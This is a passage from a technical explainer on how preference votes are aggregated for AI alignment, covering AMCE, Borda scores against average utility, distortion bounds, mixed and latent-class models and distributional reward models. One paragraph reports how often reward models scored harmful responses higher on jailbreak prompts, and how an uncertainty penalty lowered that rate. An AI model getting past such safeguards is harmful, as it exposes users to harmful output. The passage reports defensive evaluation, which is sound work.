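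The limits can be very wide. In the medical example, suppose that each person either always wants medical advice or never does, whatever happens to their chats. Offering medical advice then raises a policy's chance of winning by 25 to 50 points among people who want it and lowers that chance by 25 to 50 points among people who don't, depending on how much the other rule matters to them. An AMCE of plus 5 points is therefore possible with between 40% and 73% of people in favour. With a third two-valued feature, the range widens to between 28% and 88%.

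Defenders of the AMCE reply that it is meant to measure a feature's effect on an option's expected share of the vote, not to count the feature's supporters. That effect depends on how much people care about the feature compared with the others. Nearly everyone might prefer an assistant that uses their own country's spelling, but few would choose a policy for that reason. Counting supporters would make spelling look very important, but its AMCE would be close to zero. Defenders also point out that an average treatment effect in medicine doesn't count the patients who benefit either, since a drug can help on average while leaving most patients slightly worse off.

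Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree mainly about what a survey should measure. A company that has already settled its rule on stored chats needs to know how many people want medical advice, and the AMCE can mislead it about that. If the company is instead choosing among complete policies and wants to know how a feature affects their average vote share, the AMCE measures this directly.

A larger share of the vote doesn't always mean a better chance of winning, though. In the medical example, the larger group decides every majority vote. Medical advice raises a policy's average share of the vote by 5 points, but it lowers the policy's average chance of winning a majority against a random choice of the other three from two-thirds to a third.

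The AMCE also depends on how often each feature appears in the survey. Suppose the researchers want realistic policies, so they raise the share that delete chats from half to 90%. Most choices are then between policies with the same rule on chats, so the larger group's mild dislike of medical advice decides many more of them. The AMCE of medical advice changes from plus 5 points to minus 5, although everyone ranks the four policies as before.

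The AMCE can hide differences between groups, just as a pooled score does. In the trait experiment by Carroll and colleagues, an AMCE for privacy would combine the privacy-centred and disengaged types in one number. To find out how many people prefer a feature, researchers can ask about it directly while keeping the other features fixed. Conjoint data usually include too few choices per match-up to show this. With eight two-valued features, there are more than 16,000 possible match-ups between a policy that has a given feature and one that lacks it, so 1,000 people making 20 choices each would provide at most about one choice per match-up.

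## Can average utility be recovered from the votes?

A Borda score measures how often people prefer an item to others, whereas average utility also depends on how strongly they prefer it. If each person votes only once, even an unlimited number of votes may not show which of two items has the higher average utility. We can identify that item if the same people vote repeatedly, or if we assume that tastes are spread symmetrically around their average. Either way, we must assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

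### Why a vote hides strength of feeling

The logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. With β equal to 1, someone who values A 3 points above B picks A 95.3% of the time. Doubling the gap to 6 points raises this to 99.8%, so the person's votes barely change even though they care twice as much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how this can put the wrong item first. Take an option that 70% of people value at 1 and 30% value at −3, and an alternative that everyone values at 0. For the option,

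$$\begin{aligned}
\text{win rate} &= 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526 \\
\text{average utility} &= 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2
\end{aligned}$$

The option wins 52.6% of the votes, so a pooled fit scores it 0.10 above the alternative, although its average utility is lower. If the 30% valued it at −10, its average utility would drop to −2.3, but it would still win 51.2% of the votes. Even stronger objections from the minority would barely reduce that share.

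A different public could produce the same data. If everyone valued the option at 0.10, it would also win 52.6% of the votes, but its average utility would be positive. With one vote per person, both publics generate independent votes with the same odds, so the votes cannot be used to tell them apart. In statistical terms, average utility is not identifiable from such votes.

Average utility could be recovered from the votes if the chance of a vote rose linearly with utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point to an earlier model in which each person votes for one item with a probability equal to its utility to them, so an item's share of the vote estimates its average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps in utility, so the votes are most misleading when some people feel strongly and others don't.

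*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous votes can't in general reveal how options rank by average utility, and that the same holds for other continuous curves. It also illustrates the gap between Borda score and average utility with a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The paper uses a logit-type model to estimate the utility of each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Real answers can therefore produce such a reversal, but the utilities come from the model, and people were describing their own plans, not choosing for everybody.

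### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1, and that everyone votes by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. β determines how reliably someone picks an item they value at 1 over an item they value at 0. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method picks. This ratio is calculated for the worst possible public, with unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that the method may pick an item with only half the highest available average utility.

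If each person votes once and the list of items is long, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5.

Their proof uses one valuable item hidden among many ordinary ones. In a version with 100 items and a β of 5, about 20% of people value item A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group nearly always votes for A and the second group votes for A 38% of the time, so A wins 50% of the votes against every other item. Everyone is indifferent among the other 99 items, so those pairs split evenly too.

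Every vote is therefore equally likely to go either way, although A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08. The data would look the same if any other item were the valuable one, so a method can only guess, and it picks A one time in 100. A's average utility is about 2.4 times what the method's pick provides on average. Making the larger group's preference weaker and the list longer raises this ratio to the formula's 2.53.

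When people judge several pairs each, someone who has voted for A once is more likely to belong to the group that loves A, and so to vote for it again. A method could in principle use this pattern to find A, but most voting rules would not. Gölz and colleagues tip the votes slightly against A, so that it loses to every other item by majority. They show that the same limit applies to any method that gives such an item no more than an equal chance of being picked, which includes pooled scores.

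The formula also has a geometric meaning. The logistic curve is steepest at its centre, where its slope is 1/4. Between 0 and β its average slope is lower, at ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. The formula is the ratio of the two slopes, so it measures how much the curve bends. Because utilities here are never negative, the two slopes limit what a win rate can say about average utilities, written ū:

$$p_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar u_A - \ell\,\bar u_B\right)$$

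Suppose a method picks an item A that wins at least half of the votes against B, the item with the highest average utility. The left side is then zero or more, so ū_B is at most 1/(4ℓ) times ū_A, the same formula as before. A Condorcet winner always meets this condition. So does a maximal lottery, which is a random choice that no item beats by majority on average. Maximal lotteries exist even when there is no Condorcet winner. They therefore achieve the lowest distortion possible.

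The item with the highest pooled score may lose to B in a direct vote, so its guarantee is weaker. Gölz and colleagues have to compare the two items through their results against all the others. This uses the inequality twice and squares the formula. They also construct publics in which the pooled score does worse than the formula, so its true worst case lies between two limits. Their formulas give these values:

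| β | Chance of picking an item worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Distortion of pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

More reliable voters make the worst case worse, because people's mistakes carry information about how much they care. The closer someone is to indifferent, the more often they change their answer. As β rises, mistakes disappear and the votes show only which option each person prefers. In older models with no mistakes, the Borda score's distortion is unbounded. However, noisier votes move win rates closer to 50%, so it takes more votes to measure them.

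Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick a worthless item over an ideal one 1% of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a best possible distortion of 2.34, which they consider a reasonable worst case. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set. If everyone in the 100-item example valued every item 1 point more, no vote would change, but A's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much a real public has lost.

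Pooled scores can do far worse when a developer uses them to train an AI system. Training usually penalises the system for moving far from its original behaviour, so it may be unable to adopt the response with the highest score. Take three responses and a β of 5:

| | 94% of people | 6% of people | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 6.6% |
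| C | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | – |

If 95% of the responses in the comparison data are like C, the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. B then gets a higher score than A, even though A would beat B by 69% to 31% in a direct vote. If the AI system almost never writes responses like C, and the penalty stops it from learning to, training moves it from A towards B, which has a third of A's average utility.

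In examples of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the choice of one item in a pair can depend on the other, the loss has no limit. Nash learning, which trains a system to produce a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average, keeps the same guarantee as a maximal lottery in all these cases. The exponential loss arises when the comparison data differ greatly from what the system writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly pooled scores can do when the two match.

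### Asking the same people again

Repeated votes show how consistently a person chooses. If someone picks A over B with probability p, and we know β, the log-odds of p give the gap between their utilities for A and B. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many times each person must judge the same pair on the same task.

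Two votes each are not always enough. The following two publics have opposite average preferences, with β equal to 1:

| | Public that favours A on average | Public that favours B on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 20% of people pick A | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the other 80% pick A | 40% | 60% |
| Average gap in utility between A and B | +0.115 | −0.115 |
| Share who pick A twice in two votes | 29% | 29% |
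| Share who pick B twice in two votes | 29% | 29% |
| Share who pick A three times in three votes | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| Share who pick B three times in three votes | 17.3% | 19.7% |

Two publics can produce identical data when each person votes twice, yet differ when each person votes three times. If p is a person's probability of choosing the first option, the chance of any sequence of d votes from one person depends only on the population averages of p, p², ..., p^d. Two publics that share these averages therefore look the same after d votes per person. Their average utility gaps may still differ, because a person's utility gap is the log-odds of p, which can't be written exactly as a weighted sum of these powers.

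Powers of p can approximate the log-odds very closely, however:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

With d votes per person, an analyst can estimate the first d terms, and the error from omitting the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao therefore find that the number of votes needed per person rises only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility the analyst wants to detect. Making Δ ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of votes per person. They also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

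The obvious approach does much worse. It estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limits it to the possible range and averages the results. But if someone's true gap is at the top of the range, any error makes the estimate too low. This bias shrinks slowly as repeats are added, so making Δ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many.

One of Aiyer and Shao's solutions changes how each person's votes are converted into an estimate. If a person picks A in W of d votes, the estimate is the difference H_W − H_(d−W), divided by β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With three votes, the difference is 1.83 for three wins, 0.5 for two, −0.5 for one and −1.83 for none. On average, the estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of the series. For the two publics above, the average estimates after three votes are +0.008 and −0.008, which have the right signs but are far too close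 to zero.

The number of repeats also depends heavily on β, which Aiyer and Shao treat as fixed. With utilities between 0 and 1, ten votes per person are enough to keep this estimator's bias below 0.01 when β is 1, but nearly 300 are needed when β is 5. Another of their estimators collects a random, usually small number of votes from each person and gives extra weight to long unbroken runs of votes for the same item. In one set of simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 votes per person on average, although a few people had to vote many more times.

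Existing data rarely include repeated votes by the same person on the same comparison. In January 2024, Arena's dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user, and people usually vote on a new prompt each time. The theory also assumes that repeated votes are independent, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look as if they feel strongly.

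A deeper difficulty is that people can have a consistent preference without feeling strongly about it. Someone might always pick the answer with fewer exclamation marks but hardly care about the difference. Utilities estimated from this person's repeated votes would still show a large gap between the answers.

Shirali and colleagues use only two votes from each person to estimate how much people's utilities vary, and then correct the predicted win rates for that variation. This improves the fit in many cases, but it doesn't help in the 70–30 example, because the correction accounts for how widely tastes vary but not for how lopsided they are. Even with the exact variance, it would raise the estimated gap from 0.10 to about 0.50, further from the true value of −0.2.

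The developer can recover average utility exactly if it knows what groups exist and can ask a member of each group about every pair. Suppose two groups of equal size have utilities of 1 and −3 for an option, compared with the alternative. If one member of each group votes, both pick the option 3.5% of the time and both pick the alternative 25.6% of the time. The ratio of these chances is e^(−2), and −2 is the sum of the two utilities. This works for any number of groups because multiplying the groups' odds adds their utilities.

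Shirali and colleagues propose a training method that learns only from pairs on which all the groups agree, and they prove that no method that trains the AI directly on the votes can correctly use the rest. Their method discards 71% of the pairs in the two-group example, and unanimous votes would be rare with many groups.

### When disagreement is symmetric

Anonymous single votes are enough if people's tastes are symmetric around the average. This means that for every person who likes A more than the average person does, compared with B, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Write t for the average gap in utility between A and B, and e for how far a person's own gap differs from it. With β equal to 1, A's win rate is

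$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(t + e)]$$

where the average is over people. If t is zero, people with deviations of e and −e cancel out, because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so the win rate is exactly one half. The win rate rises with t. A therefore wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher than B's.

Aouad and colleagues build their sign estimator on this result. The estimator selects scores that place the winner above the loser in as many votes as possible, ignoring the size of the gap between their scores. With a short list of items, this means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Under symmetry and with enough votes, that ranking orders the items by average utility.

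A standard pooled fit can get the average weights wrong even under symmetry. Suppose people judge responses on brevity and warmth. Half of them give brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so warmth shouldn't affect the ranking. But if the differences between responses follow a standard normal distribution, the pooled fit gives warmth about 23% of the weight of brevity.

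Aouad and colleagues explain this by showing that, with normally distributed differences, the pooled fit is a weighted average of people's tastes:

$$\hat w \;\propto\; \sum_i a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = \text{average of } p_i(1 - p_i) \text{ over the pairs}$$

Here w_i is person i's taste weights, and p_i is their chance of picking the first response in a pair. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 for an undecided person and about 0.05 for someone who picks one response 95% of the time, so the fit counts people less when their votes are more predictable. In the example, people who care about both qualities vote more predictably, so they count about two-thirds as much as the rest.

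The formula in Aouad and colleagues' paper implies that as a person's tastes get stronger, the discount grows in proportion, so their total influence levels off. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that, in the limit, the people who care most have no influence on the fit. For example, if one person's weights have a combined length of 1 and another person's tastes are ten times as strong, the second person has about 1.9 times as much influence.

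The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 AI personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They turned these estimates into taste weights, simulated votes from them and tried to recover the average weights. They measured the error as an angle, where 0° is perfect and 90° means the estimate is unrelated to the truth.

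| | Standard pooled fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ordered differently from average utility | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with twelve times the variance in tastes | 18% | 11% |

The personas' tastes were not built to be symmetric, so the method can help without perfect symmetry. But multiplying the variance in tastes by twelve raised the standard fit's angle only from 63° to 74°. Much of the original error therefore probably came from other sources, such as having too few votes to estimate 2,880 taste weights. The personas' "true" utilities also come from a language model's estimates of how likely each choice is, rather than from feelings about the responses.

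The sign estimator recovers only the order of items, not how far apart they are. Halving its error takes about eight times as many votes, compared with four times for a standard fit. Finding the best scores exactly can be computationally infeasible, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen.

Symmetry is a common assumption in economics, where many models assume that people's tastes are normally distributed. It also holds when two groups of equal size want opposite things. But if a public consists of two groups of different sizes, tastes can't be symmetric on any pair of options the groups disagree about. The 70–30 example breaks the assumption, and the sign estimator would rank the option first, as the standard fit does.

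A compromise option can cause the same problem. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones.

| Length | People who want long summaries | People who want short summaries | People who prefer medium ones | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
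| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either alternative but have the lowest average utility. For instance, two-thirds of people mildly prefer medium summaries to short ones, while the other third strongly prefer short ones.

The types found by Carroll and colleagues suggest that symmetry can hold for one pair and fail for another. Between privacy and avoiding harm, the 13% of people who are privacy-centred lean about as far one way as the 8% who are safety-conscious lean the other, and most people are close to neutral. Between privacy and solidarity, a small group strongly favours privacy and no group favours solidarity as strongly. Privacy still comes first for both pairs, by majority and by average, because asymmetry reverses the order only when the vote is fairly close. One vote per person can't reveal asymmetry, but three votes per person on the same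 pair can, as in the two publics above.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Developers could ask people directly how much they value each item. PRISM and CoVal both collected ratings. A single rating can express a strong preference that a vote would hide. But people use scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 8.

One remedy is to stretch each person's ratings so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. This can change the result. Suppose the three groups from the first section, who were choosing among a brief reply (A), a brief reply with an explanation (B) and a step-by-step walk-through (C), gave their utilities as ratings:

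| | Share | Ratings of A, B and C | Stretched ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a hurry | 55% | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 5, 0 |
| People who want reasons | 30% | 3, 5, 4 | 0, 10, 5 |
| People who cannot follow the other two | 15% | 0, 1, 10 | 0, 1, 10 |
| Average | | 3.65, 3.85, **4.35** | 5.50, **5.90**, 3.00 |

The walk-through wins with the original ratings, but the explained reply wins with stretched ratings. The ratings can't show which version is right. People in a hurry may have given 5, 4 and 3 because they cared little, or because they avoid extreme numbers. Original ratings also reward exaggeration. If people in a hurry gave the brief reply 10 and everything else 0, it would win easily with an average of 6.4. Stretching limits how far anyone can exaggerate, but it assumes everybody has the same amount at stake.

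Some critics object that no choice or rating can show that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. This is true of votes, because they determine only the product of a person's utilities and their β. Aiyer and Shao's method therefore has to assume that everyone has the same β. If careful readers have a higher β, the estimated average gives their tastes more weight than those of people who skim.

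Differences in where each person's zero lies are easier to deal with, because raising all of one person's utilities by the same amount changes neither their votes nor the order of the options by average utility. It can change the order if we rank options by the utility of the least satisfied person. Suppose two people value A at 1 and 5, and B at 3 and 2. B is better by this measure, by 2 to 1. If we add 5 to all of the first person's utilities, A is better, by 5 to 2, although neither person would vote differently. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities keep the same order after such shifts. Their result doesn't determine the weights, and they choose equal ones because they think unequal weights need a strong justification.

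Aouad and colleagues defend adding up utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem uses people's preferences among gambles to measure how strongly they feel about outcomes. Someone who would take a 10% chance of their favourite outcome and a 90% chance of their worst over the certainty of any outcome in between must value the favourite far above the others. Society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities if its preferences among gambles are also consistent, it is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, and it treats people symmetrically.

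The theorem doesn't fully answer the objection. A person's choices between gambles show how their own gains and losses compare, but the unit of each person's scale is still arbitrary. Treating people symmetrically has no definite meaning until we decide how those units compare. Aouad and colleagues also acknowledge that their utilities concern outcomes that are certain rather than gambles, and the randomness in a person's votes is not a gamble that person has chosen to accept.

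Information from outside the votes can sometimes make the comparison reasonable. In the three-group example, people in a hurry lose a little time if they get the walk-through, while the third group can't use the other two replies at all. A developer could confirm this by testing whether people can follow each reply. That evidence would be a better reason than a rating of 10 or a record of consistent votes to give the third group's preference more weight.

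## Can differing groups be modelled instead of pooled?

An analyst who suspects that a public is divided can keep the Bradley–Terry formula but give each person or group their own scores. If u_iA is person i's utility for item A, then

$$P(i \text{ picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{iA} - u_{iB})}}$$

Giving each person a separate score for each item means estimating 100,000 scores in a survey of 1,000 people on 100 items, and few people cast more than a few dozen votes. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how tastes vary from person to person, and this assumption largely determines the results where votes are scarce.

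### Group scores with a common mean

A hierarchical model assumes that groups differ, but usually not by much. Each group's utility for A comes from a normal distribution around a mean that all groups share:

$$u_{gA} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A, \sigma^2)$$

The model pulls each group's scores towards the common mean, more strongly for groups with fewer votes. Suppose groups are on average indifferent between A and B, and the utility gap between the two options varies across groups with a standard deviation of 0.5. One group picks A in 8 of 10 votes and another in 800 of 1,000. Both groups picked A 80% of the time, but the model estimates the probability of picking A at about 60% for the first group and 79% for the second.

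A hierarchical model pulls estimates based on few votes towards the overall average, so that a few chance votes don't look like a distinctive taste. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collects clinicians' judgements on tasks in mental healthcare, uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model for this reason, with separate parameters for each annotator. But a small group with truly unusual tastes will also look more like everyone else than it is.

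Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, model each respondent's preferences individually rather than by group. In a wiki survey, people vote on pairs of ideas and can add their own for later respondents to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office ran one about making the city greener. It started with 25 ideas and ended with 269, and respondents had contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

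The model uses normal noise instead of Gumbel noise because this makes the computation easier. For respondent j and ideas k and l,

$$P(j \text{ picks } k \text{ over } l) = \Phi(\theta_{jk} - \theta_{jl}), \qquad \theta_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, 1)$$

where θ_jk is how much respondent j values idea k and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With around 1,500 respondents and 250 ideas, there are about 375,000 values to estimate. The New York respondents gave about 22 responses each, so most of them never saw most of the ideas. For roughly nine in ten of these values, the model has no vote by that person on that idea and relies on other people's votes.

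Salganik and Levy expect this step to cause the most trouble. In their example, vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. If someone never saw the idea "more bike racks in Manhattan", the model estimates their opinion mostly from vegans' votes. The model also treats a person's tastes for different ideas as unrelated, so voting often for cycle lanes wouldn't raise that person's estimated value for bike racks.

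An idea's final score is the chance that a randomly chosen respondent prefers it to another randomly chosen idea. This is a Borda score in which every respondent counts equally, however often they voted. Computing it took about 36 hours per survey, and its correlation with a simple win percentage was about 0.95.

### A distribution of tastes

Mixed logit has no groups and treats people's tastes as draws from a continuous distribution. Let x be the differences between A and B in qualities such as brevity and warmth, and let w be the weights a person gives to those qualities. The chance that a random person picks A is

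$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}\, f(w)\, dw$$

The analyst chooses a shape for f and estimates its mean and spread. According to Aouad and colleagues, the version with normally distributed tastes is the standard model of differing preferences in economics. The integral has no simple formula, so software usually approximates it by averaging the logistic function over many random draws of w.

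Mixed logit doesn't need group labels, but it works much better with several votes per person. If the gap in utility between A and B is normally distributed across people with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, A wins about 61% of votes, the same share as if everyone had a gap of 0.46. People would repeat their choices far more consistently in the population where the gap varies, but detecting this requires more than one vote per person.

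The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of traits. The ten trait weights in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues would need ten means and 55 variances and covariances. An analyst can set the covariances to zero, but this assumes that how much someone values privacy is uncorrelated with how much they value fairness.

Assuming a normal distribution can also determine which item ranks first. In the previous section's 70–30 example, an option won a narrow majority of votes although its average utility was negative. A mixed logit fitted to one vote per person would give that option a positive average utility, because a normal distribution is symmetric.

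### A few hidden types

A latent-class model assumes that the public consists of a few types, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and that the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which. Fang and colleagues write the pooled win rate for H types as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h\, \sigma(u_{hA} - u_{hB})$$

where ω_h is the share of people in type h and σ is the logistic function. Carroll and colleagues found their privacy-centred and safety-conscious types with a model of this kind. Analysts often fit it by expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

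1. **Expectation.** For each person i, calculate the probability r_ih that they belong to type h. If L_ih is the probability that type h would cast all of this person's votes, then

$$r_{ih} = \frac{\omega_h L_{ih}}{\sum_k \omega_k L_{ik}}$$

2. **Maximisation.** Refit each type's scores to everybody's votes, weighting person i's votes by r_ih. Then set each share ω_h to the average of r_ih over all people.

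Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, and the analyst stops when the estimates settle. In the earlier example, two groups of equal size have utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0) for A, B and C. The first step gives someone who picks A over C a 64% chance of belonging to the first group, or 96% if they also pick A over B.

The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so analysts run it from several starting points. They must also choose the number of types. Adding a type never worsens the fit to the votes already collected, so they need new votes or a penalty for complexity to judge whether the extra type helps. Even then, the types may be convenient summaries of tastes that vary smoothly from person to person.

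*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies the same two steps to a model of user behaviour, and suggests random sampling when the expectation has no exact formula. *MiCRo* (2025) lets each type's share vary with the prompt. The model can then represent people who agree about code but disagree about politics, although a type is no longer a fixed set of people.

### How many votes per person?

With one anonymous vote per person, the data contain only the win rate for each pair. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same win rates, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

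Even so, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores of two hidden Bradley–Terry groups can almost always be recovered. The two results are compatible because the second assumes exactly two groups that each follow the logistic formula. With m items, there are 2m − 1 unknowns (m − 1 score differences per group and the share of one group) and m(m − 1)/2 win rates, so there are enough win rates only when m is at least five.

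One exception is the earlier case of two equal groups with exactly opposite utilities, where every win rate is 50%. A pooled model can also fit the data almost perfectly, as in the earlier three-item example, so types estimated from anonymous votes deserve little trust.

Several votes per person show which choices go together. Suppose there are two groups, votes within each group are independent, and the analyst assumes no particular curve. If everyone answers the same two questions, the four possible pairs of answers give three independent shares. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the size of one group and each group's chance of picking the first option on each question. Three questions give seven independent shares and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

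Repeating the same question shows how settled people's choices are, but it can't identify people who have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three publics that would all split 50–50 on a forced choice:

| Public | Gives the same answer twice | Picks "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a view, but it varies from moment to moment | 50% | 0% |
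| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the noise in the first case, offer two versions in the second, and ask a different question in the third. In simulations based on their own model, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell these cases apart only by combining ordinary votes, repeated votes and votes with a "no preference" option. An and Du make a related argument that developers may need three-way or other richer feedback to separate hidden groups.

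### A spread of scores for each response

Some reward models estimate how much a response divides people without trying to identify the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each response a mean score m and a spread s, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

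If A's mean is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of votes. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64%. A second version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed list, then adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

The 2023 experiment used Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness votes, without telling the models which question the raters had answered. To measure the effect of this missing information, the team calculated

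$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average of } s^2}$$

A lower value means that more of the variation in scores comes from the spread within responses.

| Votes used for training | r² with a mean and spread | r² with a fixed list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

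Both versions gave the mixed data the lowest value. However, 0.53 is the value for the mixed data in one version and for the harmlessness data in the other, so a single value doesn't show whether raters disagreed. Noisy voting also widens the spread.

The team then tested whether the spread could help against jailbreaks. The standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The new models did so more often, at 30.5% with a mean and spread and 32.1% with the fixed list. When the team penalised responses with uncertain scores, these rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. With this penalty, the models agreed with people's helpfulness choices 66.4% and 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

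The improvement came from the penalty, which reflects a decision to be cautious when raters conflict. For jailbreaks, this favours the harmlessness raters. On a question of taste, the same penalty would count against a response merely because people disagree about it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a model in which rewards have probability distributions.

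### Sets of reward models

A response's spread doesn't show whether the people who like it also like another response. Halpern and colleagues instead train a small set of reward models, each of which ranks all the responses in its own way. If model j has weight α_j, the share of the set that prefers A to B is

$$\hat p_{AB} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[\,r_j(A) > r_j(B)\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if model j scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the share of people who prefer A, for every pair. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

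A small set can come close to perfect calibration. If we picked k people at random and copied their preferences exactly, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. But nobody can observe people's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even when the win rate on every pair is known.

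They therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later model on the remaining error, adjusting all the weights after each addition. This requires several judgements on each pair but no record of who made them.

They tried the method on four datasets, which averaged 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. One dataset used scores from AI models instead of people. In many cases, sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always picks a winner could achieve. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

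A pooled Bradley–Terry model would be a harder benchmark than a single ranking. If people split 63 to 37, a model that only picks the winner has a squared error of at least 0.37², or about 0.14. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 63%, so it has no such minimum. The experiment shows that several rankings describe disagreement better than one, but doesn't show that they predict vote shares better than a pooled Bradley–Terry model.

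Models can also match a group's split on every pair and still produce rankings that nobody in the group holds. The two groups described earlier both split evenly on every pair but ranked the items differently. Two models that copied the second group's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the first group, yet one of them would put B first, which nobody in the first group does.

### Do these models predict votes better?

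The possible gain depends on the information the model has about each voter. In the example with utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0), a model given only the pooled win rates would always predict that a voter will choose B over A, and would be right 61% of the time. Adding each voter's group would raise this to 84%. Adding only the voter's choice between A and C would leave it at 61%, because B would still be the better guess whichever they chose.

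The gains in direct comparisons on real AI preference data have been small. The four types found by Carroll and colleagues predicted individual choices only slightly better than their pooled model did. In the 2023 experiment, before any penalty, distributional models trained on the mixed votes predicted 68.4% and 66.2% of helpfulness choices, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Those models had no information about who was voting or which instructions the raters had followed, so a large gain was unlikely. Halpern and colleagues don't report accuracy, because their data don't identify voters and their aim is to match vote shares.

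Modelling each person may not be the best way to estimate average utility. In simulations with AI personas, Aouad and colleagues found that the sign estimator, which needs only anonymous votes, compared favourably with methods that track each person's votes and model differences in taste.

### Groups with larger scores

Once an analyst has scores for each group, it is tempting to average them, weighted by the size of the group. But a group with larger scores can then outweigh a bigger group. Suppose 60% of people are in the first group and 40% are in the second:

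| | First group | Second group | Average | Second group, halved | New average |
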